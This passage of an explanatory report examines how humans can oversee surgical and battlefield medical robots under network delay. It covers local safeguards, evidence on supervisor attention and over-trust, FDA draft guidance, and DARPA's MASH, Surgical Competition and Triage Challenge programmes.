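The calculation assumes that the supervisor can see the error. But an instrument may press on a vessel hidden behind a fold of tissue, or the video may freeze, as it often did on the low-orbit satellite link that Deng and colleagues simulated. The supervisor cannot detect an error that occurs during a freeze until a new frame arrives, so a 2-second freeze can use up half of the 4 seconds.

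### Which safeguards have to be local

Any safeguard that must act within about a second should run on the computer beside the patient. That computer can limit force, slow the instrument near a vessel and keep it out of zones the surgeon has marked. If the computer checks the instrument's position 1,000 times a second and the brakes take 0.1 seconds, it can meet the 0.4-second limit with almost 0.3 seconds to spare.

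The robot must also respond to a lost link on its own, because a remote stop command can no longer reach it. Engineers can design the robot to move only while it keeps receiving permission. In telesurgery, for example, NeuRobot halts after 250 ms without a packet. Permission sent by geostationary satellite is about 0.3 seconds old when it arrives, so this design handles a broken connection but not a fast error.

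Local safeguards can fail when they rely on the same map of the anatomy as the robot. A rule that keeps the instrument 5 mm from the bile duct works only if the computer has located the duct correctly. If the robot has mistaken the duct for something else, the rule may protect the wrong tissue. A force limit gives more independent protection because a force sensor does not need to identify the tissue, but it would not prevent a gentle, accurate cut through the wrong tube.

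A remote expert is well placed to catch that kind of mistake, as long as the robot waits. The times below are illustrative, except for the 0.4 seconds calculated above.

| Error | Time to harm | Who or what can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument 2 mm from a vessel moves towards it at 5 mm/s | 0.4 seconds | Local computer |
| Robot pulls a stitch too hard | Tenths of a second | Local force limit |
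| Instrument drifts slowly towards a vessel | Several seconds | Local computer, or a watchful person on either side of the link |
| Clip applier surrounds the wrong tube | None until it closes | Remote supervisor, if the robot pauses first |
| Stitches are too far apart | Hours or days, when the join leaks | Remote supervisor, from an image of the finished join |
| Patient does not need the operation | None until surgery begins | Clinician who reviews the case beforehand |

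A remote clinician can therefore diagnose, choose the plan, give approval when the robot pauses, and inspect the result, even over a slow link. The clinician can do this with the still images in the earlier data budget, as long as they show enough detail. A remote clinician can be relied on to stop a moving instrument only if it moves slowly.

### How well people watch machines

Detection time, which the timing condition treats as fixed, depends on whether the supervisor is paying attention and willing to doubt the robot. The experiments with STAR, SRT-H and the rabbit robot measured how well the robots performed, not how quickly their supervisors noticed mistakes. When something went wrong with the fourth rabbit and with the mouse, a software limit stopped the machine before a person did. Two cases prove little, but they fit the view that protection that has to act fast should be automatic.

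In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026), deputy director of the FDA office that reviews surgical devices, set out the FDA's concerns about human supervision. Her slides warn of several problems. A machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt, clinicians may defer to the machine when it is wrong, and operators may lose track of the patient's condition because they have less to do. Users may also distrust the machine and reject good actions. Agler gives no measurements for surgical robots, so the best figures come from other fields.

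Lapses of attention are the longest-studied failure of oversight. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for up to two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. A clinician supervising a robot that sews evenly for an hour would have a rather similar task, although surgery is more engaging than a dial. A supervisor who approves a step every few minutes has more to do than Mackworth's volunteers did.

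The closest evidence on over-trust comes from breast imaging. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Approving a robot's plan is much like reading an image beside a suggested answer, so clinicians may catch fewer errors at an approval step than their skill alone would indicate. One remedy would be to have the clinician mark the target before the robot displays its choice, which takes longer but makes disagreement visible.

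Clinicians who rely on automation may also lose skill. At four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for finding polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, and other changes at the centres might explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it is a problem for any plan in which a surgeon mostly supervises and operates by hand only in an emergency, when the operation is hardest.

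The more reliable a robot is, the less practice its supervisor gets at catching errors. STAR's frequent retries in live pigs would keep any supervisor alert. But a robot that failed on one stitch in 1,000 would make one error in about 50 joins of 20 stitches each. Its supervisor might go for months without seeing a failure and then have a few seconds to recognise one. Simulator sessions with planted errors could provide this practice and would also measure detection time directly.

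A clinician needs longer to take over than to press a button. In a 2019 analysis of 129 studies of automated driving, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and others found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control, with wide variation between studies. That average would just fit within 4 seconds over a geostationary link, given the delays in the table. But a driver already has the road in view and the wheel in a known position, while a surgeon has to work out what the instruments are holding, match the hand controllers to them and decide what to do next. In King's peg experiment, performance suffered as the computer began to share control, which suggests that the moment of transfer is itself a risk.

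It therefore makes sense to separate stopping from takeover. If the robot can reach a safe state by itself, the surgeon can take 20 seconds to study the picture before touching the controls. If no safe state exists, such as when an artery is open, a slow takeover can be as harmful as the original error.

### One clinician, several robots

Whether one expert could direct several robots, as the Indianapolis workshop suggested, depends on the kind of oversight the expert provides. Agler describes a similar hope for self-adjusting ventilators, which could let staff manage more patients during a pandemic. Staff usually have longer to respond to a problem with a ventilator than to one with a moving surgical instrument.

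Approvals are fairly easy to share. Suppose each robot pauses 20 times an hour and each approval takes 30 seconds. One robot then occupies the clinician for 10 minutes of the hour, so six robots would fill the hour completely. Queues would form well before that. If the requests come at random, the chance that a robot finds the clinician busy with another one is

1 − (5/6)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of other robots. It is 31% with three robots in total and 52% with five. The wait does little harm if each robot pauses where nothing is bleeding and no clamp is cutting off an organ's blood supply.

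Continuous watching is much harder to share among robots. A clinician who looks at three screens in turn, for five seconds each, leaves each robot unwatched for 10 seconds at a time, which is longer than the 4 seconds available even for the slow error. Automatic alarms could direct the clinician's attention to the right screen, but detection would then depend on the alarms.

Emergencies set another limit. If each robot has a 5% chance of needing a takeover during an hour, the chance that at least one of four robots needs it is

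1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

While the clinician operates one robot by hand, the other three have to pause or continue without supervision. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but robots at one field hospital might share a satellite terminal, in which case a single fault would cut them all off.

Anaesthesia offers a comparison, because one American anaesthesiologist often directs staff in several operating rooms at once. Burns and colleagues (2022) found that death or serious complications followed 5.06% of operations when the anaesthesiologist covered an average of one to two overlapping operations, and 5.75% when the average was three to four. The study was observational, and a trained colleague was present in every room. A supervisor with only a robot and a medic at the other end could presumably oversee fewer patients safely, at least for tasks more demanding than approving plans.

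### Responsibility without time to act

Philip Chiu, dean of medicine at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, expects surgeons to keep responsibility and control while AI assists them by automating some routine tasks. He said this in Macau in December 2026, according to dnoticias.pt's *Cirurgia robótica avança com IA, mas médicos têm que continuar no controlo* (2026). Chiu is a clinical partner of the robot maker Cornerstone Robotics, and his team has started clinical trials of AI-assisted robotic surgery.

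When the surgeon makes every movement, responsibility and control go together, but supervision can separate them. A hospital might name a remote surgeon as the responsible clinician even though the robot moves too fast for that surgeon to stop it. The timing condition is a reasonable test of who could have prevented an injury. If the network delay and stopping time alone exceeded the time to harm, the supervisor could not have prevented the injury by pressing the stop button. The decisions that mattered were the manufacturer's choice of speed and safeguards and the hospital's choice of link and procedure. If the supervisor had 3 seconds to respond and a clear picture, the case against them is stronger, though given the evidence on attention, a court should probably not expect a perfect response.

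To apply such a test, investigators would need synchronised records from both sites, showing when each frame appeared on the supervisor's screen and when each command reached the robot. Video from the patient's side would show an obvious error but not that the supervisor's picture had frozen.

The distinction also matters for consent. Patel, Saikali and colleagues list patient consent among the ethical issues in telesurgery, along with the risk that remote work will distance surgeons from their patients. A patient told that "a surgeon will supervise the robot" could reasonably assume that the surgeon can stop it in time. An honest explanation would include who will be in the room and what that person can do.

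Some of these questions lie outside the authority of device regulators. In its programme for a panel with regulators, the Society of Robotic Surgery asked which parts of telesurgery are device issues and which concern infrastructure, licensing, payment, liability or a hospital's approval of individual surgeons (SRS, 2026). The panel was also to discuss how to move to a safe state when a connection fails. That problem belongs to several of these categories, since the manufacturer designs how the robot stops, the network company supplies the connection and the hospital provides the person who takes over.

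### The FDA's draft guidance and workshop

The FDA held a public workshop on robotically assisted surgical devices in 2015 (FDA, *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices*, 2015). On 24 September 2026, it issued draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before they sell such devices (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page document with criteria for latency, system stability, control of the instruments, the surgeon's view, cybersecurity, clinical data and training.

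The FDA's draft concerns ordinary teleoperated robots. According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an insurer's summary, it excludes remotely teleoperated and autonomous systems, although the FDA notes that some recommendations may be relevant to them. It also excludes catheter robots. The draft therefore does not settle what evidence a manufacturer would need for either telesurgery or supervised autonomy.

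The draft defines teleoperation as local when the console is in the same operating room as the patient-side equipment, and remote otherwise. A console in the next room is therefore remote, even if its cable adds less than a millisecond of delay. This makes some sense for oversight, because a surgeon in another room takes longer to reach the patient. But it also groups that console with one on another continent, for which the timing condition gives a very different result.

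The boundary with autonomy is less clear. Medmarc reports that the draft covers robots under a qualified practitioner's "direct control or supervision". A robot that sews while a surgeon watches could fit that description and still count as autonomous. Agler treats autonomy as a spectrum that includes autonomous tasks in robotic surgery. One of her examples is Moon Surgical's Maestro, which moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument centred in the picture. A badly aimed camera can hide an error, but it does not cut anything, so the surgeon usually has time to re-aim it.

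Adding autonomy can also change the route to market. Most moderate-risk devices belong to Class II, and manufacturers can bring many of them to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. Agler warns that a Class II device with autonomous functions may instead need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show safety and effectiveness directly. She lists user testing, bench tests, animal studies and clinical studies as possible ways to reduce the new risks. User testing could include the missing measurement of how often supervisors stop a deliberately introduced error in time, and manufacturers could repeat it over the worst communication link they intend to support.

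In a white paper on AI regulation, the surgical society SAGES (2025) argues more broadly that the present classes suit devices with fixed functions but fit poorly with systems that combine hardware and AI. An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 explores an alternative for devices based on generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the level of scrutiny would depend on both the device's clinical significance and its autonomy. Before sale, the device would undergo a "competency assessment" modelled loosely on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The FDA paper is not policy, and it is uncertain whether its approach would apply to a robot like SRT-H. A staged assessment would suit such robots, though, because regulators could permit one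 step, such as placing clips, before the rest of an operation.

The FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on remote and autonomous robots, the two kinds that the draft leaves out. In *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to describe their experience and discuss how to evaluate benefits and risks. Medmarc reports that the agenda also included terminology, technical considerations and future policy. The agency is considering both kinds together, so neither has an obvious advantage in future rules. Some robots that perform planned steps already have clearance, but telesurgery in the United States still depends on research exemptions.

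The draft may change. RAPS reports in *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* that industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements, align it with other guidance and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. Cybersecurity matters more when the supervisor is remote, because an attacker who could block or delay the stop command would remove the oversight without touching the robot. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on surgical robots is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

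ARPA-H, another part of the US health department, is already funding more autonomous machines. Medmarc notes that in August 2026 the agency announced up to $175.3 million over five years for projects that include robots to treat strokes. Their developers will have to design the animal and clinical studies while the FDA is still deciding how to judge them.

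## Robots for casualties in the field

Supervised robots should have their best chance close to the fighting. A Role 1 facility, the level of military medical care closest to the front, normally has medics but no surgeon. In a large war, evacuation may take days, and an enemy may jam the links that a distant surgeon would need. Yet American military programmes in the 2000s tried manual control with automated helpers, and DARPA's current programme on internal bleeding aims directly at full autonomy.

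### Remote surgeons near the front

The Trauma Pod project, which began in 2005, aimed to build a surgical unit that the military could set up quickly for soldiers who might otherwise die before reaching a combat hospital. *Trauma Pod* (2009) describes the project's first phase, in which a surgeon teleoperated a robot to perform selected procedures on a patient phantom. Other robotic arms did the nurses' work autonomously, so the patient could be the only person in the room. They changed the surgeon's tools and delivered supplies at least as fast as human nurses, and the system counted the supplies automatically.

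This automation reduced the staff needed near the front but not the dependence on the communication link, because the surgeon still steered the instruments. It also covered the easier tasks, since a robot can fetch a clamp from a fixed rack without having to recognise shifting tissue. The project's long-term vision included autonomous surgery as well as teleoperation, but the demonstration automated only the supporting roles.

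Schaaf and Boca (2021), in *Enabling Robotic Telemedicine Capabilities in Austere Environments*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, studied how poor field networks would limit what a surgeon could do with the Taurus-M, a teleoperated robot. They consider robots of this type capable of telesurgery, but only over robust, low-latency networks, and they expect the network to determine where and how the military can use robotic surgery.

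The Navy still plans to have robots controlled by hand aboard ships, as in its cadaver study, but a ship has more room and power than an aid station. In 2026, surgeons teleoperated a humanoid robot in operations on animals. Such a robot might be easier to carry ashore and could in principle do other work between casualties, but a surgeon would need much the same communication link to control it.

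### Bleeding that a tourniquet cannot stop

A medic can press on a leg wound or tighten a tourniquet above it, but neither works on a torn liver. DARPA's MASH programme targets this kind of bleeding, which doctors call non-compressible torso haemorrhage. The programme's manager, the physician Willis (2025), told possible bidders in the presentation *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)* that such bleeding dominated the potentially survivable deaths in America's "war on terror" and would become a bigger problem in large-scale combat.

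The casualty may show no blood on the outside. Willis treats the loss of 40% of the body's blood as lethal, which is 2 litres for an adult with 5. A very small leak can reach that total in 48 hours:

0.012 mL per second × 172,800 seconds ≈ 2,070 mL

If a robot closed a large tear but missed a leak of about one drop every four seconds, the casualty could still die within two days.

Military surgeons currently treat internal bleeding through an incision 18–35 cm long and try to finish the repair in under 30 minutes. Patients in civilian robotic surgery, by contrast, have had scans and several appointments, are not losing blood, and may spend up to five hours on the table. A robot for DARPA's MASH program would have to work quickly, without planning, through openings smaller than 5 cm, while the patient bled. At Role 1, medics now check for internal bleeding by physical examination and occasionally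 with handheld ultrasound, according to *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

DARPA has limited the programme to the abdomen and the space behind it, and has excluded the chest. The programme leaves out holes in the bowel and the contamination they cause. It also leaves out injuries that kill in under 30 minutes, since DARPA assumes the system could not reach those casualties in time.

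### Finding the bleed, then stopping it

The programme has two phases. In the first, which lasts 24 months, teams must show that a robot can find bleeding in a large animal. In the second, which lasts 12 months, the robot must also stop the bleeding.

| Task | Target for Phase I | Target for Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Detect active bleeding | Positive and negative predictive values above 90% | Both above 95% |
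| Identify the bleeding vessel or organ | Correct more than 90% of the time | None |
| Pinpoint the site along a vessel | Within 1 cm upstream, never downstream | None |
| Inspect the abdomen | Under 1 hour | None |
| Move the tool to all key regions | Under 1 hour | None |
| Stop the bleeding | Tool works when a person positions it | Within 1 hour; blood collected in the body stays below 30% of total volume for 48 hours |

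DARPA considers locating a bleed harder than detecting one. A camera may be useless in an abdomen full of blood, so Willis suggests searching without seeing the wound. Sensors inside the blood vessels could measure how a leak changes pressure and flow, while X-rays or ultrasound could search from outside them. For the first method, a computer can simulate

sensor readings = f(location and size of the bleed)

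The robot has to work in the opposite direction, from the readings to the location of the bleed. Running an accurate simulation for every possible location would take too long with a patient on the table. Engineers can instead simulate many bleeds beforehand and train a neural network on the results to estimate the location from new readings. The estimate can only be as accurate as the simulation, which may include vessels that a bullet has moved or destroyed.

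The rule about upstream and downstream exists because blocking an artery just upstream of the hole stops blood from reaching the hole, while blocking it downstream leaves the hole bleeding at full pressure. If the robot blocks the artery too far upstream, it can cut off blood to healthy branches, so DARPA rules out keeping the aorta, the body's main artery, closed for the full 48 hours.

Training data is scarce. Willis counts seven zones of the body, each with at least three regions and two possible procedures, which gives 42 combinations before any variation in the injury. He sets the threshold for live training at about 100 pigs, or little more than two per combination. To make up the difference, he lists techniques that should each reduce the number of examples a robot needs:

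| Technique | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|
| Reusing models trained on other organs or tasks | 3–5 times |
| Imitating experts, with extra practice on failures | 5–10 times |
| Simulation | 100 times |
| Practice on removed organs and models | 10–100 times |
| Altering existing images | 10–100 times |

Multiplying the columns gives Willis's range for the total reduction, 150,000 to 50 million times. This assumes that the techniques don't overlap, but they probably do, since the robot can learn about variation in appearance from both a simulated liver and an altered photograph of one. DARPA has no trauma data of its own to give the teams.

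### What the targets would mean for a casualty

A positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct:

positive predictive value = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

A bleeding detector's predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on how many of the people tested are bleeding as well as on the machine. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of people without one. Among 200 casualties, 100 of them bleeding, it would raise 95 true alarms and 5 false ones, a predictive value of 95%. If only 20 of the 200 were bleeding, it would raise 19 true alarms and 9 false ones, and the value would fall to 68%. DARPA plans to include animals without bleeding in some of the final trials, but the predictive value measured there would apply to soldiers only if medics sent the robot a similar proportion of bleeding casualties.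 Because the machine decides whether to treat in MASH, a false alarm could lead to an operation that a surgeon might have stopped.

The 48-hour target is also easy to misread as a survival rate. It limits how much blood collects inside the animal, and a government team will study survival separately, including what fluids and other care a patient would need. The limit is still demanding. DARPA wants to test on injuries that cost an animal about 20% of its blood in the first hour and that half the animals would survive untreated. For an adult with 5 litres, that is 1 litre in the first hour, and the 30% limit is 1.5 litres. If the first hour's loss counts towards the limit, only 0.5 litres remains for the next 47 hours:

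500 mL ÷ 47 hours ≈ 11 mL per hour

The robot would have to cut the average rate of bleeding by about 99%.

A system could also meet the one-hour limit for stopping bleeding and still be too slow for some casualties within the programme's scope, such as one who would die after 45 minutes. The medic's fluids might keep such a casualty alive until the system stops the bleeding, but a forward unit may not have enough of them.

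None of these figures is a result. Full proposals were due in November 2025, so a 36-month programme could not finish before late 2028. DARPA has budgeted $32.4 million for several teams, about as much as ARPA-H may give Siemens Healthineers alone for its stroke robot. The money covers a demonstrator, which teams will test on animals, and the preliminary design of a portable version, but the programme does not include building that version. The demonstrator has no weight limit, but teams must be able to take it to a test site twice.

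### The medic's hands and the machine's decisions

MASH partly reverses the division of labour in supervised autonomy. The medic may place the robot beside the casualty, change its tools and move an ultrasound probe as the machine directs. DARPA also assumes that someone has already made the openings for the instruments. The machine has to find the bleeding and decide whether and how to treat it. Willis excludes proposals that leave medical decisions to the medic, and any that aim below Level 5.

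A Level 5 robot on Yang and colleagues' scale needs no human. The label fits MASH only loosely, because the robot may be unable to work without the medic's hands. But MASH meets the part of the definition that matters for oversight, because no clinician approves the treatment. The medic's main medical judgement is choosing which casualties to bring to the machine. The medic must be free to leave after the procedure, since Willis also excludes systems that need continuous monitoring once the bleeding has stopped.

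A weak link alone would not justify letting the robot act without a surgeon's approval. At the rate of bleeding in DARPA's test injuries, an adult would lose about 17 mL of blood during a one-minute pause for a remote surgeon's approval. In that minute, the surgeon could review a scan and approve blocking an artery, and even a geostationary satellite would add only about a second of delay. The robot could handle the fast movements locally, as the timing condition requires. With a slow but working link, the surgeon could therefore check for false alarms with very little extra blood loss.

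The arrangement fails if the link is jammed or no surgeon is free to answer, and the case for full autonomy is then stronger. Willis bases his argument on the second problem: he describes Role 1 as severely short of trained people and wants to stop bleeding without a surgeon. He does not mention communication links. DARPA could have asked for a robot that sought approval when it could and acted alone when it could not. Such a robot would need all the abilities of a Level 5 machine to act alone, which may be why the programme concentrates on those abilities.

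A MASH robot would need to be far more capable than the robots that have operated in laboratories. The robot that removed rabbits' appendixes worked on healthy animals, with a surgeon starting each phase. A MASH robot would have to deal with torn organs in unfamiliar positions and possibly several bleeds at once.

### A shortage of surgeons

DARPA gives the same reason for a second project, a competition for autonomous trauma surgery. On its *Surgical* page, it says the number of available surgeons could make the difference between life and death in a large war or mass-casualty event. The competition offers $3.5 million in prizes. Teams will show how well their robots work alongside a human surgeon, perform critical tasks independently and learn new tasks from a few examples. The scored event runs from 20 to 26 March 2027, after a workshop in January.

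A shortage of surgeons calls for different robots than a shortage of bandwidth does. Suppose 20 casualties each need an hour of surgery and four surgeons are available by video link. If each surgeon controls one robot, the operations take five hours in total, however good the network is. If each surgeon can supervise three robots, they take two hours. With 20 robots that need no surgeon, they take one. Telesurgery saves surgeons the travel, but each can still treat only one patient at a time. Supervised and full autonomy remove that limit but need more robots, 12 and 20 in this example instead of four, and an army would have to buy, carry and power them all.

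The competition differs from MASH in the role it gives the surgeon. DARPA wants robots that first assist surgeons and "eventually" operate independently, so a team can earn credit for a robot that a surgeon directs. This sequence is closer to the one Rahman and colleagues proposed, although DARPA's argument does not depend on the communication link.

### Robots that find the wounded

The most complete field test so far was the DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year contest for drones and ground robots that help medics with triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency. It involved no surgery. The final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, won and received $1.5 million.

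RoboScout used custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots. The drones mapped open ground while the Spots searched buildings and looked under vehicles. According to TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, ground robots had to stay at least 2 metres from casualties and drones at least 6 metres. The robots never touched anyone, and medics gave all the treatment.

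To measure a pulse from that distance, a Spot pointed a camera at the casualty's face. Each heartbeat changes the colour of the skin very slightly, and software converts the changes over time into frequencies and picks out the pulse. A longer recording gives a finer measurement:

spacing between measurable rates = 60 ÷ recording time in seconds

Heart rates must differ by 6 beats per minute to be told apart in 10 seconds of video, and by 2 in 30 seconds, though software can estimate values in between. The contest accepted errors of up to 5 beats per minute. A second camera measured breathing from chest movement. RoboScout also won the prize for accurate vital signs, worth $12,500 (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*).

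UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, says that RoboScout and its medics found every casualty the organisers had placed. A baseline group of medics working without robots found about half. In the last round, RoboScout's medics stopped treating people five minutes before the end to review their priorities, and the team noticed that three casualties who had seemed stable were bleeding internally. A runner-up that used only drones was very fast but could assess each person only once, so it would have been less likely to notice such a change.

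The comparison with unaided medics is useful but somewhat uneven. The baseline team had two medics, and an assisted team added up to ten machines and a crew of up to six. The drones also went in before the medics. In an earlier exercise in Virginia, the robots had a ten-minute head start (Tucker, 2026, *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*). Six extra medics might also have found more people, although a remote crew is safer and could in principle serve medics at several sites.

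The casualties in DARPA's Triage Challenge were manikins and about 500 trained volunteers, who had wounds made with make-up and warmed artificial blood. Volunteers cannot fake a dangerous heart rate, so the organisers used people on exercise bikes for fast pulses and endurance athletes for slow ones. A cyclist's fast pulse is a fair test of whether the camera can measure heart rate, but not of whether the software can recognise shock. Jeremy Pamplin, the DARPA manager in charge of both this challenge and the Surgical Competition, says the teams still need to check their models on data from real trauma patients.

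### What counted as autonomous

DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) let the crew steer the machines by hand but required software to locate casualties, assess their injuries and assign their triage categories without help. The crew could not mark a casualty on an image or even confirm a category that the software proposed. In the rounds with medics, a team earned 15 bonus points, on top of a score out of 100, if the machines moved autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario.

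RoboScout used manual control for nearly 40% of each run, just under the limit for the bonus, according to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026). The rules probably influenced this figure, so it may not reflect how much help the robots needed. A team that wanted the bonus had to stay within the limit but had no reason to stay far below it. The manual-control clock also ran whenever an operator entered a marked zone around the controls, counting at least one second each time. Time that one person spent steering one drone could therefore count as manual control even while the other machines moved by themselves. The figure shows that the winning team found manual control worth using, but not how well the robots would have done without it.

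The contest reproduced only some of the communication limits found in the field. Teams had no internet or cloud computing, because DARPA expects both to be scarce after a disaster. RoboScout did most of its processing on the robots. But each team had a local wireless network for sending data and steering the robots. The courses' listed difficulties included darkness, smoke, rubble and stairs, but not jamming. The operators were also on the same site, so the contest tested manual control only over a short link.

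Sending the results required very little bandwidth. Medics saw coloured pins on a map, and each report to DARPA had to include one image. Each semi-final scenario had 34 casualties, so if an image took 200 KB, the reports would total about 7 MB. Over 25 minutes, that averages 0.04 Mbps, far less than the video an operator needs to drive a robot through a building. On a poor long-distance link, the crew would probably lose the ability to steer before the ability to report. This supports the claim about bandwidth in the case of triage, where the robot can do useful work by observing and its mistakes do not directly cut anyone.

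Stopping is also simpler for a triage robot. The rules advised teams to make small indoor drones land in place if the connection failed, because flying back to the launch point could cause a crash. A drone on the floor loses time but leaves the casualty no worse off, whereas a surgical robot may be holding an artery when it stops. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a surgical robot would work without a link.

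### From assessment to treatment

According to TecnoAndroid, Pamplin sees physical help as the next step for the robots, but warns that moving an injured person without knowing exactly what is wrong can cause further harm or death. DARPA had already begun looking for robots that could give such help. *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (Peck, 2026) describes "medicbots" that would drag the wounded to safety, inject drugs and splint broken limbs. These tasks need no surgeon, and a remote medic could approve an injection over almost any working link, so they may suit supervised autonomy better than abdominal surgery does.

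The military projects do not follow a single order:

| Project | Who moves the instruments or robots | Who decides on treatment | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma Pod | Remote surgeon, with automated nurses | Surgeon | Patient phantom |
| Navy telesurgery | Remote surgeon | Surgeon | Cadavers |
| Triage Challenge | Software and human operators | Medics, using the robots' assessments | Actors and manikins |
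| MASH | Robot, with a medic's help | Robot | Animal tests planned |
| Surgical Competition | Robot, with or without a surgeon | Depends on the task | Scored event due in March 2027 |

For surgery near the front, teleoperation has a longer record than supervised autonomy, though that record does not include operations on wounded soldiers. Supervised surgery has strong advocates and promising results in animals, but none of these projects has given it a comparable field test. If MASH reached Role 1 as planned, before any supervised robot, the claim that supervised autonomy comes first where communication links are poor would be wrong in the setting where it seemed most likely to hold.

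Supervised use could still come first because of how Willis plans to seek approval. Willis intends to apply for separate FDA authorisations for finding a bleed and for stopping one, and to add the first ability to civilian surgical robots while work on the second continues. Surgeons already control those robots, so they would decide whether to trust the bleed finder and would make the repair themselves. The programme's first product might therefore be an aid to manual control, even though the programme excludes anything below Level 5.
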